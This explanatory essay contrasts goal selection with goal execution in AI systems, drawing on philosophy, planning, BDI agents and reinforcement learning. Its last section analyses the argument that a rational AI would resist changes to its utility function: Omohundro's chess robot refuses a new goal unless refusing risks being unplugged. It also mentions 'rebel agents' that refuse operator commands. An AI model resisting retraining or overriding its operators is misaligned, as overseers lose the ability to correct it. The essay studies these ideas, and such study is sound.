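# Separating goal selection from goal execution in the design of AI systems

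## What does it mean to select a goal, and what does it mean to carry one out?

Goal selection means deciding which outcome a person or system is to bring about. Goal execution means finding and taking the steps to achieve that outcome. People who work on artificial intelligence use this distinction to classify systems by whether they choose their own goals or only pursue goals that people give them. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle had already separated wishing for an end from deliberating about how to reach it, and philosophers still argue about where one stops and the other starts.

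A manager asks an assistant to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon that opens on Monday at nine. The manager is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf someone else acts. The assistant is the agent, a person or software system that takes a series of actions in the world towards a goal. The goal is the outcome to bring about, here the manager's presence at the conference on Monday morning. To reach it, the assistant needs to arrange a flight, a hotel room and possibly a new passport for the manager. Each of these is a subgoal, or instrumental goal, which the assistant pursues only because it helps to reach another goal.

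A final goal is one that somebody pursues for its own sake, and going to Lisbon is probably not a final goal for anyone. The manager goes there to find customers, wants customers so that the firm survives, and so on up to something that needs no further reason. The same outcome can therefore be the main goal of the assistant's task and an intermediate step in the manager's plans.

Agents also differ in their planning horizon, which is how far ahead, in steps or time, they consider the results of their actions. An assistant who considers only the purchase buys the cheapest plane ticket, but one who plans as far as Monday morning notices that the cheap flight lands at 2 a.m.

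Software often works towards a goal expressed as an objective function, a numerical score that the system is trained or programmed to raise. Suppose a booking program scores each flight as −(price + *w* × hours), where *w* is the value in euros of an hour of the manager's time. A direct flight costs €180 and takes three hours, while a flight with a change costs €120 and takes seven. If *w* is 40, the direct flight scores higher, at −300 against −400. Lowering *w* to 10 changes the scores to −210 and −190, so the slower flight ranks first. The two scores are equal when *w* is 15.

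The calculation also has to account for uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* sets out a maximising view of rationality, on which an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility. To find an action's expected utility, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. If the change of planes brings a one-in-ten chance of having to buy a €200 replacement ticket, the expected price of the slow flight rises by €20, and the two flights are now equally good if an hour is worth €10. The assistant can look up the one-in-ten chance because it is a fact about the airline, but the value of an hour, *w*, is part of what the manager wants, so whoever sets *w* selects part of the goal.

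### Two kinds of autonomy

*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy, terms that suit machines as well as people. Executive autonomy is freedom to decide how to reach a goal that someone else has set. Motivational autonomy is having goals of one's own and deciding whether to adopt the goals of others. The assistant who picks the airline has executive autonomy, while someone who stays at home after deciding that conferences are a waste of time is exercising motivational autonomy. A later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011), calls motivational autonomy the complete or true form of autonomy and treats executive autonomy as something less.

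He also insisted that autonomy is a relation. An agent is autonomous from someone, in some context, for some goal, and may lack autonomy when any of these changes, so we can't say how autonomous a system is without specifying from whom and for what. The assistant is autonomous from the manager in choosing a seat, but depends on the finance office for a fare above the company's limit. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, added that belonging to an organisation reduces an agent's autonomy but can also enlarge it, by giving the agent powers and resources. The company's credit card, for example, comes with rules but pays for flights that the assistant could not afford alone.

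Where an agent's goals come from also matters. In Castelfranchi's list, some goals are inborn, built in by a designer, or written in from outside in a way that leaves the agent no real choice. An agent learns other goals, and it can discover subgoals by reasoning, since planning creates means. It also adopts goals from others in response to an order, a norm or a request. Because the agent could refuse to adopt a goal, it must have some motive for adopting it.

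Castelfranchi defines adoption as follows. Agent *x* adopts goal *p* from *y* when *x* comes to have *p* as a goal because *x* believes that *y* has it, and the goal stays tied to that belief. If the manager cancels the trip, an assistant who had adopted the goal drops it, but one who had also come to want a weekend in Lisbon would still be looking at flights. Castelfranchi thinks that disinterested adoption is rare, and quotes Adam Smith on the butcher and the baker, who provide our dinner out of self-interest. In other cases, two agents depend on each other to achieve a common goal, and each helps the other for the sake of that goal.

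By this account the human assistant has both kinds of autonomy, being free to choose the flights and also to refuse the errand or resign. A simple booking program may have as much freedom in choosing flights, but it works towards a goal that someone wrote into it. The two could buy identical tickets, so a wide choice of means is no evidence that an agent has goals of its own. That alone is reason to keep Castelfranchi's two terms separate. They leave open whether a machine could have final goals of its own, and how designers might build goal selection and goal execution as separate pieces of software.

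### Making a vague goal specific

The terms "goal selection" and "goal execution" fit best when the goal is definite enough to act on. Many goals are not, and the instructions that convey them are underspecified, meaning they leave open choices that their author would care about.

Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, uses the example of Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and their main contractor, Matra Transport, spent about half a billion francs during the 1970s and 1980s. The traveller was to sit down, enter a destination and read the newspaper until the seat arrived there, without changes or stops. People who sit in traffic every day might want this built, but Millgram objects that the description doesn't specify what to build. No supplier can bid on a part from it, so the designers first have to finish deciding what they want. Philosophers call this work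 specification, and it comes after the wish and before the first practical step.

Aristotle seems to leave no room for asking whether this belongs to selecting the goal or to carrying it out. "We deliberate not about ends but about means," he wrote. A doctor does not deliberate whether to heal, nor an orator whether to persuade, nor a statesman whether to produce law and order. Each assumes the end and works backwards through the steps that would bring it about, until they reach something they can do now. They then start with that step. For the trip, the chain runs back from the hall at nine to a hotel on Sunday night, an evening flight, and opening the airline's website. Aristotle defended the restriction by arguing that deliberation has to stop somewhere, since a person who was always deliberating would go on forever.

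The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* traces to David Hume a modern tradition that makes a similar division, in which a person's desires supply the ends and reason finds the means. On that view, specifying a goal should be a matter of either desire or calculation, but it does not look much like either.

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, traced the difficulty to the word "means". Aristotle's phrase translates more literally as "things toward the end", which Wiggins said could cover two sorts of thing. One is something that causes an end already settled, as a cloak keeps out the cold or a drug relieves pain. The other is a constituent, something whose existence counts as all or part of the end. A person who looks for constituents is working out what the end is. Wiggins held that Aristotle considered this an intellectual problem and assigned it to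 practical wisdom.

Aurel Kolnai had gone further in *Deliberation is of Ends*, which Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, cites for the view that people choose only ends. Cammack herself thinks Aristotle meant it when he denied that people deliberate about ends. She argues that if deliberating about things toward the end includes deciding what counts as the end, then "deliberation about the end" has no separate meaning, and the distinction Aristotle kept repeating disappears. She also notes that when Aristotle inquires into happiness, he writes of considering, examining or defining it, never of deliberating about it. Deliberation in his sense covers only what is in the deliberator's power, and he thought that nature, not individual choice, gives human beings their ends.

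This reading of Aristotle is persuasive, and it conflicts with the opposing view less than it might seem to. Cammack accepts that people reason about what their ends amount to, but denies that Aristotle called such reasoning deliberation. Her opponents are also still right that a doctor may not ask at the bedside whether to heal, but did ask earlier whether to become a doctor. An end can be fixed during one task and open in another. For example, the assistant takes the Lisbon conference as given on Thursday, though on Monday the manager was still wondering whether to go.

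Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats specification as a relation between two ends or norms, distinct both from deducing a case from a rule and from finding a means to an end. For example, "get to Lisbon for under €200 without a night in an airport" is a more definite form of the end "get to Lisbon cheaply". It does not follow logically from the first version, since many other specifications would fit equally well, and it is not a cause of the first. Richardson raises the objection that people may well modify their ends as they deliberate, but that this does not make the modification rational. In his earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), he asked how to avoid specifying ends arbitrarily, and noted that a person's other ends bear on the answer. A manager who also wants to give a good talk on Monday has a reason to rule out the night in the airport. This is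 a fair reply for people who specify their own ends, but it helps much less when somebody else does the work, since an assistant in the first week of the job does not know the manager's other ends.

### A pleasant evening

The gap is widest when the instruction names little more than a quality. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams (1981) gives the example of deciding what would make for an entertaining evening, given that one wants entertainment, and calls the answer a constitutive solution. If the manager, now in Lisbon, asks the assistant to plan a pleasant evening, the assistant could book a concert, arrange a dinner with old colleagues, or leave the manager alone with a novel and an early night. The taxi to the concert hall is a means in the ordinary sense, whereas the concert, if the assistant chooses it, is what the pleasant evening will consist of.

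Now suppose the plan goes perfectly and the manager is bored. The tickets were valid, the taxi came on time and the orchestra played well, so the assistant carried out the goal "take the manager to this concert" correctly. The mistake was the assistant's earlier choice of what would count as success. The assistant made only part of that selection, because the manager had already decided on a pleasant evening, which limited the goals the assistant could choose.

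Perhaps, instead, "pleasant" stands for a feeling in the manager that comes in degrees, and the concert is a cause of it, as a drug might be. The assistant would then have selected nothing and merely made a bad forecast. That account is better when the manager has settled tastes and the assistant knows them well. But it requires the standard to exist before the planning starts, and often it does not. Williams observed that deliberation can add and remove desires, as when a person imagines an outcome more concretely and stops wanting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, John Dewey built an ethics on the idea that people try things to see what works without a firmly fixed conception of what "working" is. If the manager learns only from the assistant's three suggestions that a quiet night was worth wanting, there was no earlier standard for the assistant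 to forecast, and whoever draws up the list of options helps select the goal.

### Three questions to ask of any system

If specification lies between selecting a goal and executing it, then asking whether a system "chooses its own goals" will often get a muddled answer. Three narrower questions work better: who supplied the goal, who decides what it leaves open, and who can change it. None of the writers above proposed these questions as a set, but the following sections apply them to each system as a working test.

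The three questions are easy to answer for the trip to Lisbon. The manager supplied the goal and can change or cancel it, and the assistant chooses the flight and the hotel within limits set by the finance office. For the pleasant evening, the first and third answers are the same, but the second matters far more because the assistant decides nearly everything about the evening. In a charitable trust, no single party selects the goal, but each question still has a clear answer. The founder supplied the purpose, such as the relief of the poor of a parish, and the trustees decide each year who counts as poor. After the founder dies, changing the purpose may require a court.

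The distinction matters for safety because a system confined to goals that people give it seems easier to predict and correct, and it seems easier to hold someone responsible for what it does. An observer who knows the goal can roughly predict the result without following every step. A principal who dislikes what the system is doing can withdraw or replace the goal. If the system causes harm, there is a person whose instruction started it. If a system picked its own goals, an observer would first have to find out what they were, its makers might have no instruction to withdraw, and anyone it harmed would have more trouble finding someone responsible for the choice of goal.

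## How do designers build goal selection and goal execution as separate parts?

In many AI systems, the goal is a piece of data. One component writes it, and another reads it and works out how to achieve it. Molina (2026), in *What is an intelligent system?*, calls these two jobs adopting goals and selecting actions. Designers have separated them in several ways, and the example of a warehouse robot that delivers parcels illustrates the differences.

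### Planners and intentions

In classical planning, the planner receives descriptions of the current state and the goal state, and a model of the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects. For example, to pick up parcel 17, the robot must be at the same shelf as the parcel, and the effect is that the robot carries the parcel. Given the goal "parcel 17 is at bay 4", the planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it: drive to the shelf, pick up the parcel, drive to the bay, put it down.

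If the goal changes to "parcel 9 is at bay 2", the same program finds a different plan, because the search procedure doesn't depend on any particular goal. The planner can't change the goal. Aha (2018) adds in *Goal Reasoning* that the classical version doesn't monitor the plan's execution either, so if the parcel falls off on the way, the robot drives on to bay 4 without it.

Goals can also take other forms. Molina describes maintenance goals, such as keeping the battery above 10%, which still apply after the system has met them. He also counts preferences as goals, such as minimising travel time, which rank the possible plans. The value *w* that the booking program put on an hour of the manager's time was part of such a preference.

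Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents choose a goal before they plan. The model goes back to work by the philosopher Michael Bratman and two colleagues in 1988. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are outcomes it might pursue, and intentions are the desires it has settled on. The robot's desires might be to deliver parcel 17, deliver parcel 9 and recharge. It first makes one of these its intention and then works out how to achieve it, which is called means-end reasoning, often by taking a suitable plan from a library that programmers wrote in advance.

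Molina explains that an intention persists, which saves the agent from recalculating everything at every moment. Without this persistence, a robot halfway to bay 4 might turn round whenever a new order made another parcel look slightly better. The agent drops the intention when it succeeds, when success becomes impossible, or when the goal no longer matters, for example because the customer has cancelled the order. An adopted goal, in Castelfranchi's sense, lapses in the same way.

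### Forming new goals after a surprise

Aha uses the term "goal reasoning" for when agents keep reasoning about the goals they are pursuing and may change them. It is most useful when the human operator is sometimes out of reach and designers can't list the right goal for every situation. If they could, the agent would only need to look up its goal.

In the best-known version, goal-driven autonomy, the planner produces a plan and predicts the state that will follow each action. The system then (1) compares these predictions with its sensor readings, (2) looks for an explanation of any discrepancy, (3) forms a new goal in response, and (4) ranks that goal against its existing goals. It sends the highest-ranked goal to the planner.

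Aha and his colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory tested this on a small underwater vehicle that had to survey a region and return. During the survey, a simulated surface vessel crossed the area. If the vessel sent out sonar pings, the software registered a discrepancy, explained it as a hostile vessel within range, and formed the goal of retreating to a safe point. This goal outranked the survey until the pinging stopped. If the software detected engine noise without pings, it also registered a discrepancy but formed no new goal. The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in Chesapeake Bay.

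Aha acknowledges that these scenarios were simple. The vehicle selected a goal that its operator had not given it, but it did so by applying the team's rule that the right response to pings was to retreat.

In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026) tested how much an additional goal helps by simulating a boat sent to rescue 18 survivors from the coasts of nine islands. The boat could carry two people at a time, and waves could knock them overboard. One version of the agent could form the goal of going back for lost passengers when it found some missing on its return to base, and the other could not. In batches of 100 runs, the first version saved many more people whenever waves covered at least 10% of the map, but its missions took longer. When the researchers limited missions to 1,000 time steps, the advantage almost disappeared, and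 only a small gain remained in the roughest seas.

In this design, the same planner forms goals and plans how to reach them. The program first calls the planner to formulate goals, using methods the designer wrote, and then calls it again with the selected goal. Goal selection and goal execution are therefore separate steps, but they don't require different kinds of reasoning.

According to Aha, most goal-reasoning agents follow their operator's commands and consider other objectives only when the operator is unavailable. His group also studies "rebel agents", which can object to a command or refuse it, for instance because they have information the operator lacks. A rebel agent comes closer to Castelfranchi's motivational autonomy. Aha warns that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained", and asks for guarantees that any change of goal will stay consistent with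 the operator's intent.

### The warehouse robot recharges

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes an architecture that assigns goal selection and goal execution to different modules. A reactive module pursues goals in the outside world, while a proactive module monitors the system's own condition. When the battery runs low, the proactive module assembles a set of goals that would solve the problem, such as recharging at station A, recharging at station B or replacing the battery. It checks which are feasible and permitted, selects the most useful one, and passes it to the reactive module to carry out.

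Suppose the warehouse robot is on its way to fetch parcel 17 with 22% of its charge left. The delivery will use 15%, which would leave 7%, below the 10% minimum the designers set. Station A is close, but another robot will occupy it for half an hour. Station B is free, and reaching it takes 4%. The warehouse has no spare batteries. The proactive module therefore selects station B.

The delivery planner now receives the goal "the robot is at station B with its battery at 80%", in the same format as "parcel 17 is at bay 4", and returns a route followed by a charging action. The plan would have been identical if a supervisor had typed in the goal. The delivery waits while the robot carries out this plan. Rizzo and colleagues' design keeps goals in a stack, where a new goal goes on top and the old one is deferred until the new one is finished.

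The robot as a whole selected the goal of recharging, because nobody told it to recharge at that moment, but its planner received the goal from another part of the robot. Recharging is still only a subgoal that serves the deliveries the company wants. The designers set the minimum battery level, the proactive module chose the station, and an operator can change the goal if the software provides a way to edit the stack.

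The same pattern continues above and below the planner:

| Level | What it receives | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse manager | Ship today's orders by six | Which orders go first |
| Fleet software | The ranked orders | Which robot takes which parcel |
| Robot's goal manager | Parcel 17 to bay 4, battery above 10% | Whether to deliver or recharge first |
| Planner | Robot at station B, battery at 80% | The route, as a series of waypoints |
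| Motor controller | The next waypoint | Wheel speeds |

What each level selects becomes the goal that the level below carries out.

### Learned policies that take a goal as input

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It learns a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning adds the goal *g* as a second input, making the policy π(a | s, g). At a junction in the warehouse, the probability of turning left might be 0.95 when *g* is bay 4 and 0.03 when *g* is station B.

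*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact code for the goal that the policy takes as input and R_g is a function that measures progress towards the goal. For bay 4, z_g could be the bay's coordinates, and R_g could equal 1 when the robot is within half a metre of them and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of these rewards over many goals, usually giving later rewards less weight.

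The algorithm can also learn from failed attempts. If the robot aims for bay 4 and ends up at bay 6, the algorithm can relabel the attempt as a successful trip to bay 6. With this technique, called hindsight relabelling, the policy can learn about several goals from one run.

The formula π(a | s, g) does not specify where *g* comes from. In the simplest case, a person supplies it. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained agents to reach commanded goals in simulated movement and object-handling tasks, without demonstrations or external rewards. Their networks had up to 1,024 layers, while most earlier work had used about two to five. Performance improved twofold to fiftyfold over the standard version of their algorithm. The agents became much better at carrying out goals, but they still did not choose which goals to pursue.

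In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one learned policy can set goals for another. The upper policy takes the main goal *g* and selects a subgoal *g′*, and the lower policy, π(a | s, g′), chooses the actions. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent for Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 17 goals such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe. A language model with seven billion parameters picks subgoals from a text description of the scene, and a network with two million parameters turns each subgoal into moves. Another component estimates which subgoals the small network can achieve from its current position, and the language model chooses mostly among those.

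The hierarchy's clearest advantage was in reusing skills for new goals. The researchers trained the agent for 250,000 steps and averaged the results over five training runs. It succeeded in 91% of attempts at "collect 4 woods", a goal it had not practised. FuN, an older hierarchical method whose subgoals are points in a learned numerical space, succeeded in 8%, and a language model that chose elementary moves directly succeeded in 7%. The language model did better than the agent at making a wooden pickaxe, a goal both had practised, with 75% against 47%.

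Carta and colleagues also designed the lower level to take over sequences that the two levels learn to complete together. At first, the language model may have to select "collect wood" and then "place table". Once the small network has learned the whole sequence, the language model can select "place table" directly, and the small network collects the wood as part of carrying out that goal. The division between goal selection and execution therefore shifts during training.

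Finally, the agent can generate *g* itself. Colas and colleagues call such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". An autotelic agent observes its situation, samples a goal, tries to reach it, and scores the attempt with its own R_g. It then updates its policy. More advanced agents also update their goals, their measures of success and how they choose what to try next. Simpler agents still count as autotelic if they pick their goals, even when people supply the list of possible goals and the tests for success.

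The warehouse robot would be autotelic in this sense if it spent the night practising routes it chose itself, favouring those where it was improving fastest. In the morning it could use the same policy for deliveries, with the staff now supplying *g*.

The Crafter agent practises in much this way. The MAGELLAN algorithm chose practice goals on which the agent was likely to improve, though the researchers supplied the goals and their rewards. They gave every method in the comparison the same goal sampler, so the success rates measure the value of the hierarchy and don't show whether choosing its own goals helped the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that autotelic agents in general are hard to evaluate because there is no fixed list of goals to score them against. Experimenters can test them on goals held back from training, but the results then depend on which goals the experimenters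 consider relevant.

More recent work uses language models to propose the goals. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) discusses autotelic methods alongside Voyager, an agent that explores Minecraft. A language model suggests a series of tasks for Voyager, which saves the programs that work. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) adds a goal-generation step before a language-model agent starts work. The agent proposes its own task if the user hasn't given one, and may refine or replace the user's task if there is one. The evidence from that experiment is qualitative. Such agents are also still exceptions, and *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes current AI systems as mostly reactive, driven by prompts, predefined objectives or reward functions.

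### Is the division arbitrary?

Agent57, a game-playing program from DeepMind, starts each training episode by choosing how to weight the game's rewards against curiosity. Its developers did not call this weighting a goal, and they treated the mechanism that chooses it as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues observe that Agent57 becomes autotelic, with no change to its code, if we count the mechanism as part of the agent and the weighting as a goal.

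Whether the warehouse robot selects its own goals also depends on what counts as "the system". The planner never selects a goal, but the robot as a whole selects between delivering and recharging. Molina notes that developers decide where to divide a system into subsystems to manage complexity, and that one subsystem can act as the user of another. In his example of a self-driving car, one part plans the route and requests trajectories and speeds from a second part, which steers and brakes.

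Paredes and Ruml (2017), in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, question whether goal selection needs a separate part. Matthew Klenk, Matthew Molineaux and David Aha had earlier found that a planner performed better in strategy games when they added a goal-reasoning module. Paredes and Ruml built similar scenarios on a grid, where a harvester earned 50 points for each food delivery and lost one point per move and ten for being in the same place as an enemy. Before each move, their planner generated several possible versions of the hidden parts of the map, found the best plan for each up to a fixed horizon, and chose the move with the best average result.

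The planner had no goal module, but an observer could easily have thought that it was changing its goals. On the way to a distant piece of food, the harvester found a nearer one and took that back to base instead. In another scenario it brought a defender along before any enemy had appeared, and in a third it gave up on food that it could not reach. The tests were small, with one map for two of the scenarios and ten for the other, and Paredes and Ruml did not run a goal-reasoning agent on the same maps. Still, they show that a system can behave as if it had a separate goal selector when it has none. The warehouse robot could also do this if its planner's model includes the battery, because charging can then appear as another step in the delivery plan.

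Paredes and Ruml suggest that harder problems may need several levels of planning, with the actions of one level serving as goals for the next. On that view, whether something is a goal or an action depends on the level.

The distinction is therefore relative to which components we count as part of the system, but it isn't arbitrary. Once we specify those components, we can check whether the system's goals come from outside it. Castelfranchi also treated autonomy as relative in this way.

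Where we draw the boundary also doesn't change who chose a system's rewards and limits. Paredes and Ruml chose the 50 points for delivering food, whether we describe the harvester as selecting goals or as planning its moves. Likewise, the robot's designers set its battery floor, whether we call recharging a new goal or a step in the delivery.

Where we draw the boundary should depend on what we want to know. An engineer looking for a fault in the route can treat the planner as the system and take its goal as given. A customer asking why a parcel is late needs to consider the whole robot, and perhaps the fleet software too. A manufacturer could truthfully say that the planner only executes goals, but the customer still wouldn't know whether the robot might interrupt a delivery.

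### Systems without a separate goal

Engineers can also train a single network end to end, from camera images to wheel commands, with a reward for each delivery and a penalty for each flat battery. The robot might drive to a charger at 20% battery and then return for its parcel, as the modular robot does. But it has no stack with "recharge" on top, and its policy, π(a | s), takes no goal *g* as input.

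The designers expressed what they wanted in the reward function, which is part of the training set-up. Colas and colleagues explain that a standard reinforcement learner receives rewards for what it does but has no access to the function that produces them. After training, the robot can run without that function. Its network may contain a pattern that corresponds to heading for the charger, but researchers would have to find it and then show that altering it changes where the robot goes.

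This affects who can change the goal. In the modular robot, an operator can delete "recharge" from the stack during an emergency, if the software allows it. The end-to-end robot has no such entry. The operator can switch it off or take over the controls, but giving it a different goal would normally mean changing the rewards and retraining it.

Sifakis sees a gradual shift from end-to-end systems, which the self-driving industry adopted early, to modular ones. He attributes the shift to a need to understand behaviour as a combination of simpler functions. He is proposing a modular architecture himself, but modularity does have the advantage he describes, because engineers can inspect the goal that one module passes to another and test each module separately.

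A goal-conditioned policy falls between the two designs, because it has an explicit input for the goal but learns how to respond to it. The requested goal may differ from the one the policy has learned to pursue. If the other robots always queued at bay 4 during training, a robot given the goal "bay 4" may have learned to drive to the queue rather than to the bay.

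## Could a machine choose its own final goals?

The warehouse robot could choose between delivering a parcel and recharging, but both options served the company's goal of making deliveries. A machine that chose its own final goal would decide what all its subgoals are for. Several well-known writers on the risks of AI doubt that a rational machine would ever replace its final goal, because it would have to judge the new goal by the one it already has.

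In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a chess robot whose utility function, the score it uses to rank outcomes, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot would resist an attempt to make the function reward checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games of chess over its working life. If it accepts the change, it will divide its time between the two games and win 500 games of chess and 600 of checkers.

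| Option | Chess wins | Checkers wins | Score by the present goal | Score by the changed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the change | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept the change | 500 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |

Suppose a robot is offered a new goal that gives points for checkers. Accepting would be better according to the new goal, but the robot decides using its present goal, which gives no points for checkers, so it refuses. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) makes the same point about a machine that makes paper clips. While the machine is only considering a new goal, it still compares goals by how many paper clips each would lead to.

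*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) concluded that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions, though Omohundro allowed for exceptions. A system may accept a change to its goal if refusing would probably be worse for its current goal. If a refusal has probability *p* of leading the owner to unplug the chess robot for good, refusing is worth (1 − *p*) × 1,000 chess wins. The robot should therefore accept once *p* is above one half. It still decides by its old goal, since it gives up some chess to avoid the risk of losing all of it.

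Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this reasoning the finality argument and attributes it to Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others. Bostrom fears that an AI with the final goal of making paper clips could become far more intelligent than people and still convert the whole universe into paper clips. The argument has also inspired hope that an AI with the goal of serving humanity would be just as persistent.

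### Does rationality require keeping a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that a robot whose goal is to play chess could give up that goal without being irrational. Rationality about means requires an agent to take suitable steps towards the goals it has. If the robot gives up chess on Monday and doesn't play on Tuesday, it isn't failing to pursue its goals, because chess is no longer one of them.

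One critic replies with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose that goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. On the first day she still wants the wall to be blue, and she can't achieve that without pressing the button. The critic concludes that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at the moment she decides.

The online debate about the timing-problem paper also produced some useful notation. Let V_t be the agent's utility function at time *t*, and s_t the state of the world at that time. An agent could maximise the expected sum of V_0(s_t), which scores every future state by its goal at time 0, or of V_t(s_t), which scores each state by the goal the agent has at that time. The chess robot refuses checkers under V_0, where refusing scores 1,000 and accepting scores 500, but accepts under V_t, where accepting scores 1,100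 and refusing scores 1,000. A commenter pointed out that an agent using V_t would score even higher by giving itself a trivially easy goal.

Southan answered that his argument assumes neither formula. He also found it plausible that real AI systems will have preferences like V_0, but thought this would have to come from how people build them, since rationality alone doesn't require it. That seems right. Marian's critic is persuasive because wanting the wall to be blue tomorrow already means judging tomorrow by today's goal. A machine with goals of that sort will tend to protect them, but whether it has them depends on its designers or its training. Gallow reached a similarly qualified conclusion from decision theory. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises his result as showing that an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards preserving them, but won't necessarily do so.

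### Totschnig's reply

Totschnig argues that a general AI, with an understanding of the world as broad as a person's, may well revise its final goal. He first considers two objections to the finality argument, which holds that an AI would keep its final goal. The first is that people change their final goals, so machines could too. Defenders of the argument answer that evolution left human minds muddled and without a truly final goal, whereas engineers can program a machine properly. The second is that never reconsidering a goal seems unintelligent, but Bostrom warns against expecting a machine to share human ideas of good sense. Totschnig finds both answers plausible enough that he looks for a stronger objection.

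Totschnig disputes the assumption that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, relies on this assumption. Totschnig thinks an agent's beliefs affect both what its goal means and whether the agent considers the goal valid.

To show how meaning can change, he borrows Petersen's example of an AI that has used up all the paper and everyone who could clip it, and asks whether the objects it is still making are paper clips. An AI that decides they are not will stop well before it has converted the universe. Specifying the alloy and shape would not settle the question permanently, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. Someone given an old instruction about phlogiston, the substance chemists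 once thought burning materials gave off, would have to decide whether to follow what its writers meant or what they would have meant had they known modern chemistry.

This is the problem of specification again, and a machine that solves it selects part of its goal. Totschnig accepts that the goal may keep its name, but argues that in practice the AI is deciding what the goal will be. The argument is strong for a goal like "serve humanity" but weaker for winning at chess, where the rules leave little to reinterpret. Even in chess, the robot might have to decide whether a copy of itself counts as a good player.

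Totschnig argues, in his view incontrovertibly, that a general AI would understand that a goal gets its authority from some value it serves, and so would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. But understanding a value doesn't necessarily lead anyone to act on it. A historian can know why gentlemen thought honour required them to fight duels and feel no inclination to fight one. Similarly, a machine might predict everything people would say about why making more paper clips is pointless, and still choose its actions by how many paper clips they would produce.

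If Totschnig is right, people need not fear the paper clip AI, but they also can't rely on AI to serve them loyally. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on the article, questioned whether writers should project human self-images onto future AI at all.

### Goals in actual programs

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) replies to Totschnig as a computer scientist. She agrees that machines may change their utility functions, but bases her reasons on how programs work.

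Many programs don't maximise anything. A planner like the warehouse robot's would have the goal "enough paper clips", not "as many as possible". Such a system need not have a final goal. However, Dennis notes that researchers have no agreed method for adding new goals to those the system can select from.

Programs that do maximise a utility function have imperfect models of the world, since a perfect model would have to be as complex as the world. A machine that would never knowingly change its utility function might therefore change it by mistake. Programs also lack the time to evaluate every option, and some take the first one that is good enough. Suppose the chess robot accepts any option worth at least 450 chess wins. If it evaluates the checkers offer first, it finds a value of 500 and accepts the offer without looking further.

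These examples show that the finality argument doesn't guarantee a stable goal in a real machine, but they are less convincing as examples of a machine choosing its goal. A robot that changes its goal because of a prediction error does so by accident, and one that takes up checkers because it stopped calculating early hasn't concluded that checkers is worth playing.

Dennis also describes a hierarchy of utility functions, with "serve humanity" at the top and "make paper clips" below it. When there are enough paper clips, the higher function selects something else to make. Totschnig would presumably say that the top function is still a fixed final goal. Dennis doubts that having such a goal makes the machine's autonomy weak, given how flexibly it would behave. She also suggests that people might build in values to limit which goals it adopts. She is right that the machine would behave flexibly,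 but whoever wrote the top function still supplied the goal that all the others serve.

### Where do motivations come from?

*Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines autonomous agents as agents that generate their own goals from their motivations. A goal describes a state of the world to achieve, while a motivation is a desire or preference that can lead to goals. Greed, for example, doesn't describe a state of the world, but it may lead to the goal of robbing a bank.

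In one design, an agent has a store of known goals. A function scores each set of goals by how much achieving it would satisfy the agent's motivations, given the goals it is already pursuing. The agent then adopts the highest-scoring set. One example is a factory robot motivated by achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates the goal of fitting tyres to cars, but switches to recharging when its power is low, or to pausing when it is about to overheat.

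In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe give each motivation a fixed or variable strength. In the simplest version, the strongest motivation takes control. If achievement has a fixed strength of 5 and hunger rises from 2 to 7 as the battery drains, the robot leaves the cars and goes to recharge.

Motivations are meant to prevent an infinite regress. If every agent got its goals from another agent, there would be no first source of goals, so some agents must generate their own. But this leaves open who supplied the motivations. Luck and d'Inverno define a robot's "achievement" as fitting tyres on a production line, which is what the factory wants. Luck and colleagues acknowledge that designers can control an agent by choosing its motivations. Totschnig makes the same point about a design by Witkowski and Stathis, whose agents set their own agenda but do so from a given preference ordering.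 *Machine Intentions* describes the sceptic's worry that an artefact could not act of its own accord if its design specification completely determines its purpose.

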